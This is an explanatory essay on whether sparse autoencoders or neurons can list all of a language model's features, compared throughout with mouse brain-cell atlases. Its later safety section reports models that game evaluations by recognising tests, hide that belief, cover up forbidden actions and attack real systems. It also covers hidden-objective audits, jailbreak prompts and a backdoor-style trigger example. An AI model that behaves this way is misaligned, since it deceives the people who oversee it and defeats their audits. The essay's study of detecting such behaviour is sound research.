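Suppose the activity of a group of genes rises steadily from 0 to 100 along a strip of cortex. Sorting the cells into bands 50 units wide gives two types, while bands 10 units wide give ten, even if every cell in the strip has been profiled. The width of the bands is the clustering resolution. Sequencing more cells does not reveal the right resolution, and it can lengthen the list of types, because a statistical test can detect smaller differences in a larger sample.

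One solution is to publish several lists. Yao and colleagues arranged their cells in four levels, from 34 classes down to 5,322 clusters, and an atlas can be complete at one level but not at another. A survey that misses a cluster but samples others from the same subclass still includes that subclass in its list.

Coarser lists are also easier to reproduce. French and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of seven data sets from the mouse primary motor cortex, which found 70 highly reproducible cell types. Finer groupings of the cells were less reproducible.

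### Comparing the two mouse-brain atlases

If the mouse brain had a definite list of about 5,000 cell types, the two whole-brain atlases should have found mostly the same ones. French and colleagues tested this in 2025 with MetaNeighbor, a program that compared cells by the activity of 3,534 genes that vary widely between them. For each cluster in one atlas, it ranks the cells in the other atlas by how closely they resemble that cluster's cells. The score for two clusters is the probability that a random cell from the second ranks above a random cell from elsewhere in its atlas, so 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is chance. Two clusters count as counterparts if each is the other's best match.

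They found 2,009 such pairs, which include 38% of the clusters in the whole-cell atlas and 40% of those in the nucleus atlas. The matched clusters contain 50.2% of the cells and 76.2% of the nuclei.

Location supports most of these matches, although MetaNeighbor did not use it. In 80.8% of the pairs, both clusters had their largest share of cells in the same dissected region. In images of intact tissue, the centres of paired clusters were 0.43 millimetres apart on average, compared with 0.95 millimetres for the next most similar cluster.

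The atlases agree much better on general kinds of cell than on the finest boundaries between them. Nearly every cluster had a match that scored above 0.95 when the comparison included all the cells in the other atlas, but the average score was only about 0.6 when the program had to choose between the two most similar clusters in that atlas. The published marker genes were not precise enough to help, because in each atlas they pointed more strongly to their own cluster than to any other for only about 300 clusters.

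Clusters from the hypothalamus, which has many different cell types, were especially likely to lack a counterpart, and those from the cerebellum were the least likely. Unmatched clusters were typically smaller than matched ones in the nucleus atlas but larger in the whole-cell atlas, so small size is not a general explanation. French and colleagues still suspect that many small clusters come from over-splitting, in which an algorithm divides a single type because of technical artefacts or random fluctuations in gene activity.

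An unmatched cluster could also be a real type that the other atlas missed, since the two teams sampled regions unevenly and used different preparations. Or it could be part of a type that the other team divided differently. Only a missed type would make the other list incomplete, and the matching scores alone are not enough to tell which clusters are missed types.

Even clusters that match perfectly between two atlases may divide into finer groups. Both atlases have a single cluster for microglia, the brain's immune cells, and the two clusters match very well. Studies of human brains divide microglia into several clusters, so French and colleagues think finer groups may exist in mice too.

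### Splitting and absorption

The width of an SAE has a similar effect to clustering resolution. A latent in a narrow SAE often becomes several more specific latents in a wider one, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work at Anthropic. One SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. The larger dictionary has two more entries for base64, even though the smaller one already covered it.

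In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over cases that a general one should cover. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a dictionary with one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but SAE training penalises each extra active latent. If the "lion" latent's direction includes a little of the "starts with L" direction, the SAE can leave the general latent off and still reconstruct the activation well. The general latent is then inactive on "lion", an exception that would be hard to predict from its description.

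A word's first letter makes a good test because the right answer is known. *A is for Absorption* (2024) compared SAE latents with linear probes trained to recognise first letters. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes, and changing the SAEs' settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it. *Tree SAE* (2026) explains how researchers use the same task to measure absorption and splitting. They measure absorption by counting the words on which the best latents for a letter fail to detect it, and splitting by checking whether adding another latent improves detection by more than a small margin.

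Splitting adds kinds to the list, even if the larger dictionary contains no new information. Absorption makes a latent appear to miss instances that the dictionary represents under another entry. A London borough could therefore fail Templeton and colleagues' test because its mentions were spread over several narrower latents.

### Looking for canonical units

Leask and colleagues asked whether any width gives the right list. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

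"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested for completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent was "novel", meaning the smaller SAE had lacked its information. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and was now counting it twice. The paper compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. The smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but by less than the difference in width, because some of the larger SAEs' extra latents were finer versions of ones the smaller SAEs already had.

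Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them, "blue" and "square", for a blue square. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. This is sparser, so training favours it, but the nine latents contain no more information than the six.

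*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* examines how common such combinations are by training a "meta-SAE" on the directions of another SAE's latents. In a review draft, the meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

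This is good evidence that many latents are related to broader ones, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of them. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the "Einstein" latent may also have a component of its own. A model could also use a combination as a single unit, just as chemists treat water as a substance although it consists of hydrogen and oxygen.

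### One model, different dictionaries

The list can change even when the width stays the same. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting values. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that were most similar overall. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

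SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even with nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was higher after longer training and for older designs that penalise the sum of the latents' strengths.

Not all of the unshared latents were noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict quite accurately when the latent would be active. Its partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated. But a convincing description is limited evidence. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They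 recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against alternatives.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with a different seed. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The unstable latents were active less than half as often on average as the stable ones and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Deleting them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting stable latents did, even when the researchers deleted four times as many to compensate for their being active less often.

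The unstable latents did not point in random directions. As a group, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE, which suggests that the SAEs often described the same information in different ways. For example, suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional space with latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another uses

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

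These are also at right angles to each other and cover the same space. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so no latents would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Ecologists have a way to estimate a total from the overlap between two lists, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. They developed it for animals that they catch, mark, release and try to catch again. If the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ items, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

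$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one botanist finds 60 species in a meadow, another finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second botanist found 40 of the first one's 60 species, or two thirds. If the second botanist also found two thirds of all the species in the meadow, the meadow has 50 ÷ ⅔ = 75 species. The combined lists have 70, so about five are missing.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that a species on one is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when some species are easier to find than others. Suppose a meadow has 100 species, of which 40 are so conspicuous that everyone finds them, and each botanist has a one-in-six chance of finding each of the other 60. On average, each list has 50 species and the two share 41.7, so the estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 41.7, or 60, instead of 100. The conspicuous species increase the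 overlap, which makes the lists seem more complete than they are. Adding another 1,000 species that neither botanist could find would not change the estimate.

Two SAEs with different seeds have the same problem. For the Llama SAEs, the formula gives 131,000 ÷ 0.30, or about 440,000 features. But Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that recurred in every SAE were the most frequently active, and those that recurred in none were the least active. If each latent in the Pythia SAEs had an independent 42% chance of recurring in each of the eight others, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be absent from all eight. The actual share was 35%. Features too rare for any of the SAEs to learn would not affect the overlap at all.

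The estimate can instead come out too high if two lists describe the same thing differently, because their overlap then looks too small. The formula gives about 13,300 clusters for the two mouse atlases, which is implausible if many of the unmatched clusters are the same cells divided differently. Since the estimate can err in either direction, it isn't a dependable lower bound for SAEs or clusters, unlike Chao1 for species.

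Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs overlap less with each other than narrower ones do. If SAEs drew their latents from a fixed list, with each latent equally likely to be drawn, wider SAEs should overlap more, because each would contain a larger share of the list. Wider SAEs may be reaching features that are harder to find, or they may be dividing the same information in more arbitrary ways.

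### Counting neurons instead

If SAEs do not give a stable list, researchers can study the model's own neurons instead. Neurons here are the units inside an MLP whose values are combined to produce the MLP's output. The model's design fixes their number, so the list has a definite length. Describing a model by its neurons also leaves no reconstruction error.

Interpretability researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, which superposition would explain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argued instead that a neuron's responses often look unrelated only because it has gradually extended its original job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model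 Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two "poles", and estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental support. The researchers looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are", and found that about 200 neurons were enough. When they set all the other neurons to their average values, the model still favored the right verb form almost as strongly as before. When they did this to only those 200, the preference nearly vanished. SAE latents had given similarly small circuits, but with error terms that nobody could interpret. Earlier studies had underrated neurons partly because they used the MLP's output, where the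 neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Circuits made from those outputs were about 100 times as large.

However, descriptions of neurons also leave something unexplained. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. The increase is small, but the paper's descriptions mainly cover strong activations, so they leave out whatever the weak ones do. When a neuron was removed, simulating it from its description undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have undone. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really do have several unrelated functions.

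*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the result holds for other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so the largest model leaves more neurons to explain on each token.

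A list of legible neurons also would not cover everything the model knows. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, broadly support the case for neurons. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. Its description would not fully state either fact, and a complete set of neuron descriptions could leave out many facts that the model stores as combinations of neurons.

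The case for neurons may not extend to the residual stream, where many SAEs operate. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, but expects something like it in the residual stream, where information needs to be compressed much more. If so, how many features the residual stream has would remain an open question even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

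Other researchers object to the optimism more generally. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because a person could describe most neurons individually and still have little idea what they compute together.

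### More consistent dictionaries

Another response is that the instability comes from poor training methods. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, would produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes (the strengths of the active latents). The codes matter because two SAEs with the same dictionary could still detect different features in the same activation. If the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), one SAE could rebuild the activation (1, 1) from the first two, each at strength 1, while another could use the third at strength 1.41.

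To rule this out, the researchers use the condition

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

where $D$ is the dictionary, $z$ is a code and $\delta$ is small. It requires a reconstruction to have nearly the same length as its code. The difference between the two codes above is (1, 1, −1.41), with a squared length of about 4, but its reconstruction has a length of almost zero, so this dictionary fails. Nelson and colleagues proved that codes are nearly identifiable if the condition holds for the combinations of latents that occur in the data and those combinations are varied enough. The dictionaries that their improved SAEs learned roughly satisfied it.

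Choi and colleagues' method searches for the best combination of latents throughout training. They tested its consistency on two vision models and two language models. Its dictionaries from different seeds were 17.6% more consistent than the average for six SAE designs, and its codes were 35.9% more consistent. On artificial data, methods that were more consistent also recovered more of the true features.

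Consistent results could still be incomplete or wrong. Principal component analysis gives essentially the same directions every time, but few people would call them the model's features. The link between consistency and recovery is encouraging, but researchers found it in data they had built from a definite list of features, and it is disputed whether real models have such a list. A method could also give a perfectly reproducible list at each width, but a different list from one width to the next.

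### Complete enough for a purpose

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary's width to suit the task. Someone looking for anything blue needs the dictionary with separate colours and shapes, while someone looking for blue squares may prefer the one with combinations. A dictionary is then complete if it has whatever the task requires. The London boroughs are an example, because the list of 32 comes from outside the model. A neuroscientist who needs only subclasses can likewise ignore disagreements about clusters.

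Researchers can also measure how well a method performs a particular task without listing the model's features or knowing how many there are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, detected harmful text using neurons chosen by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

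This works only if the researcher can say beforehand what the task requires. A neuroscientist looking for unknown cell types has no list to check against, and neither does an interpretability researcher looking for unexpected features. The answer also depends on the text used for testing. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire papers, calls for tests on gibberish, on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on malicious prompts, because a description that works on familiar text may fail on all of these.

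## What the remainder could hide that matters for safety

An auditor who checks a language model for dangerous tendencies may not know what form they would take. The worry about what the dictionary leaves out goes like this:

1. The model represents something dangerous, such as an intention to deceive its users.
2. This representation is rarely or never active on the text that researchers use to train the dictionary.
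3. The dictionary therefore has no latent for it.
4. An audit that reads only latents misses it.

All four steps are plausible, but any of them can fail, and auditors can do more than read latents.

### Would a dangerous feature be missing?

Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking and "treacherous turns", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. Changing the strength of such latents changed what the model wrote. The researchers caution against reading too much into these findings, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things. A deception latent might be active only because the model is processing a spy novel.

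Deception is a common subject in text, so a general feature for it should not be rare. A rare deception feature would have to be much more specific, such as one for a plan to mislead the current user in circumstances that hardly ever arise. The model may have no separate feature for such a plan and could instead combine common features for concealment, the user and its own answer, each with a latent that looks harmless. An audit could then miss the plan even if the dictionary were complete.

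The choice of training text can make some concepts rare in an SAE's training data. General web text contains few conversations with AI assistants, so an SAE trained on it may miss concepts that a model represents mainly in conversation. Researchers can add conversations, or transcripts of known misbehaviour, but only for dangers they have already thought of.

Rare concepts usually had no latent of their own in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, but other latents may still respond to them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested this with photographs in ten categories, one of which, a fish called the tench, the SAEs never saw during training. The results, averaged over all ten categories, suggested that groups of latents could learn, or at least detect, a concept absent from training. This average is weak evidence about the tench itself, and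 it is easier to find a group of latents for a fish with labelled pictures of it.

### Looking past the latents

A feature can have a large effect on behaviour while contributing little variance. Suppose an activation has length 100, and a dangerous feature contributes 10 in a direction orthogonal to the rest. An SAE that drops this feature and reconstructs everything else still captures 99% of the squared length. But if a neuron in a later layer responds only to that direction, and only above a value of 5, dropping the feature switches the neuron off. If the feature is also rare, leaving it out barely changes the average FVU.

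Auditors can test whether the reconstruction error contributes to misbehaviour by rerunning a transcript in which the model misbehaved, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation. If the misbehaviour stops, and a random disturbance of the same size as the error doesn't stop it, the cause was probably in the error. Auditors can only run this test if they already have a transcript of the misbehaviour.

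Auditors can also examine the error itself. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal of a malware request in scrambled spelling, the error nodes at least made it obvious that the latents had missed the cause. An unusually large error could serve as an alarm on new transcripts, though probably a noisy one. If an SAE normally leaves 30% of the squared length unexplained, a missing feature that accounts for a tenth of the squared length would raise the unexplained share to only about 37%, and the SAE may reconstruct some ordinary tokens just as badly.

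The simplest alternative to the dictionary is to train a linear probe on the activations, using labelled examples of whatever the auditors want to detect. The probe can use information that an SAE drops. But the auditors must already know what to look for in order to label examples of it.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of ordinary and SAE-based probes in March 2025. The probes had to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers made this harder by giving some harmful requests jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. They also turned some requests into harmless tasks, for instance by asking only how many words they contained.

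They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, checked them on another 1,014 of the same kinds, and then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks. They expected SAEs to help most with these unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The results showed the opposite. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kinds, but were clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar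 kinds.

Further training on chat data closed about half the gap, so unsuitable training text was probably part of the problem. Adding the probe experiment's prompts to that data made no significant difference, which suggests that unsuitable text was not the whole problem.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations. This lowered the score by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of prompt, but on unfamiliar kinds it fell by 0.048 with the original Gemma Scope SAE and by 0.039 with the one further trained on chat. A fall of 0.048 from 0.999 means the probe ranks about one pair in 20 in the wrong order instead of one in 1,000. Smith and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction loses relevant information. If so, some of the evidence of harmful intent was in the reconstruction error, even though harmful requests are a common subject.

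They could not tell why the SAE did worse. The dictionary might lack some of the directions a good probe needs, or harmful intent might be a fuzzy category that no small set of features captures. The comparison also slightly understates how useful SAEs are, because the SAE helped the team find a flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team noticed this because a latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts so well. The ordinary probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut if they had not corrected the data.

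Even a very good probe raises mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. Out of 10 million prompts, it would flag 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A person or another system would have to check them all.

### A comparison on 113 tasks

A single task might happen to suit ordinary probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names, happy tweets and ungrammatical sentences. They also made the tasks harder in four ways that might favour SAEs: very few training examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

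For the first two settings, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods did not, on average, improve this researcher's results on new data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and overall performance would have dropped slightly. In the other two settings, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again had no general advantage.

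An earlier Anthropic experiment found a small advantage for SAE probes that pooled latents over all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that, with pooling, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. When they let the ordinary probes combine information from all the tokens too, the share fell to 8.7%.

Better reconstruction did not help much either. The researchers compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, and the newer ones were only slightly better for probing, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, says that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

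Two of their examples show how an audit can fail even when the dictionary has a suitable latent. One latent identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, but its automatically written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. Another latent detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French.

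These results are weaker evidence about missing features. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might offer only a small advantage over the ordinary probes, which learned from labelled examples of each concept.

### Finding what nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most of the negative results come from one kind of task, acting on a concept that researchers have already specified, such as detecting harmful intent or making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs have done better at discovering concepts that nobody specified. For instance, researchers found that a model writing a rhyming couplet had already selected "rabbit" as a possible last word before it began the second line. A probe could have found this only if researchers had trained it to detect "rabbit".

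Peng and colleagues also describe a study in which SAE latents helped researchers notice that people often preferred toxic responses in the data that companies use to teach models human preferences.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, to test whether investigators could discover it. The objective was to do whatever the model had learned that reward models, the networks that score answers during training, tend to rate highly. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which did not find it, had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites the extraction of a hidden goal as an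 example of what SAEs are good for.

How much the SAEs contributed is unclear, because searching the training data by meaning also worked well. The objective was also easier to find than the intention in the safety argument, because it influenced many of the model's answers and the model's training data discussed reward models at length. An intention active on one prompt in 10 million would leave much less evidence.

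Peng and colleagues point out that an unreliable latent does little harm in discovery. Once it has suggested a concept, researchers can label examples and test the idea without the SAE. This catches false leads, but it can't recover a concept that no latent suggested. Missing features therefore matter most in discovery, the task SAEs do best. A probe can make up for a gap in the dictionary only if researchers already know which danger to look for.

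### What a negative finding is worth

Suppose auditors examine $n$ transcripts and find no sign of deception. If the model deceives in a share $p$ of transcripts, and the transcripts are independent, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

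If auditors find no instance of a behavior in $n$ transcripts, they can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 such transcripts, the bound is 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. Atlas builders use the same kind of power calculation to decide how many cells to sample, but they need several cells of a rare type, while the auditors need only one instance of the behavior.

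The formula assumes that the auditors recognise every case. If they catch only a share $s$ of cases, the chance of a clean result is $(1-sp)^n$, and the bound rises to about $3/(sn)$. For example, if they catch half the cases, the bound doubles.

| Share of cases the detector catches | Bound after 10,000 clean transcripts | Clean transcripts needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.03% | 3 million |
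| Half | 0.06% | 6 million |
| One in ten | 0.3% | 30 million |
| None | No bound | No number is enough |

The bounds still allow many cases of deception when a model is widely used. If a check of 10,000 transcripts finds no deception, a service with 10 million conversations a day could still have up to 3,000 cases a day. If the detector catches only half the cases, there could be up to 6,000.

The last row describes the case that matters for the safety argument. If the dictionary has no latent for an intention to deceive and the auditors rely only on latents, a clean result is no evidence that the intention is absent, however many transcripts they read. Neuroscientists had a similar problem with earlier brain atlases, which contained the rare striatal neurons before anyone had recognised them as a type.

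Auditors can estimate $s$ by testing the detector on known cases, but the estimate is uncertain. If the detector catches 10 out of 20, its true sensitivity could be as low as 30%, at 95% confidence. Using 30% raises the bound after 10,000 transcripts to 0.1%. The guaranteed confidence also falls to 90%, because either of the two estimates could be wrong.

The known cases also have to resemble the unknown ones. If auditors had tested the "living room" latent only in English, they would have greatly overestimated how well it worked in French. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly reasons that it should lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such reasoning and still fail to detect strategic deception.

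The transcripts must also represent the conditions the bound is supposed to cover. Anthropic's existing alignment tests measured a 0% rate of misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers calculated a steering vector, the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and on one that didn't. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

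Ten thousand clean tests would have given a bound of 0.03%, more than 250 times lower than 8%. The bound would have been correct for tests that the model recognised, but badly wrong for the model's behaviour when it did not suspect a test. (The 8% is itself uncertain, because steering can have side effects.)

### How two laboratories responded

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research in March 2025, after the results on harmful intent and similar results elsewhere. Smith and colleagues still saw some use for SAEs but no longer expected them to transform the field. In December 2025, the team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would work on problems where it could measure progress on current models.

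Nanda and colleagues give several reasons. Newer models show more of the behaviour that safety researchers worry about, so researchers can study it directly. Ambitious work had made disappointing progress, and existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and act over many steps. Dictionary learning in particular left a significant error that showed "no signs of going away", and they could not say what a lower but nonzero error would mean. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much from the first half of 2024, which the team had spent improving SAEs' scores.

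The team now recommends starting with the simplest methods: prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, training probes and using steering vectors. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a steering vector from a single pair of prompts worked better than SAEs. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things researchers did not expect, but they do not claim any of these methods is enough to make a model safe.

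Anthropic had been more committed to complete explanations, but on 3 December 2026 Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its team had also shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and practical tools had become more urgent because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, so reading its visible reasoning may reveal less. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wanted to know why.

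Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the language model under study. One learns to describe an activation in ordinary language, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it and could succeed even without the model's training data.

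A written description does not depend on a fixed list of latents, so it could in principle mention a concept that no dictionary contains. But training still rewards average reconstruction, and a rare feature contributes very little to that. Training also does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main audit findings with other methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that the tool can invent thoughts the model never had, and that researchers cannot trace which part of an activation led to a description.

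Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but he says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### The case for complete understanding

Practical tools still leave very rare catastrophic behaviour hard to rule out. To bound the rate of such a behaviour at one in a billion by sampling, auditors would need 3 billion transcripts without it and a detector that never missed. Suppose a model behaves normally unless the prompt contains a particular 12-digit number. Random testing would almost certainly never find the number, but someone who understood the model's computation might see that it was checking for one.

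*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to achieve something similar. Researchers would monitor a model's training to detect structure as it forms, and use that structure to estimate how often the finished model would fail catastrophically. They could then train the model to lower the estimate. The method would not require any examples of the failure. Nor would it require a person to read a list of features, so an incomplete dictionary need not be an obstacle.

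This is still a research plan, and Winer lists several things it requires. The estimate would also depend on a description of the inputs the model will receive. If that description left out prompts with 12-digit numbers, the estimate could be as misleading as a test set without them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that people's ignorance of how their AI systems work is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He argued that recent advances had made it possible to understand these systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. His company's team has since moved towards nearer-term work, partly because models have become harder to monitor from the outside, which makes understanding their internals more valuable.

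*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, another criticism of the practical approach, argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on every task, work that scores well will survive, but work that produces understanding may not. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher wrote that people can rarely predict the use of a fundamental discovery, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its effects within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental approaches, and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI.

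Nanda and colleagues do not rule out ambitious reverse-engineering, which they call one bet among several. They disagree with its defenders mostly about how to judge its progress. They would measure it by whether it helps with real tasks, such as uncovering a hidden goal, rather than by reconstruction error. With that standard, researchers would notice if a dictionary had high explained variance but useless latents. They might also abandon a method that would become useful only once it was nearly complete.
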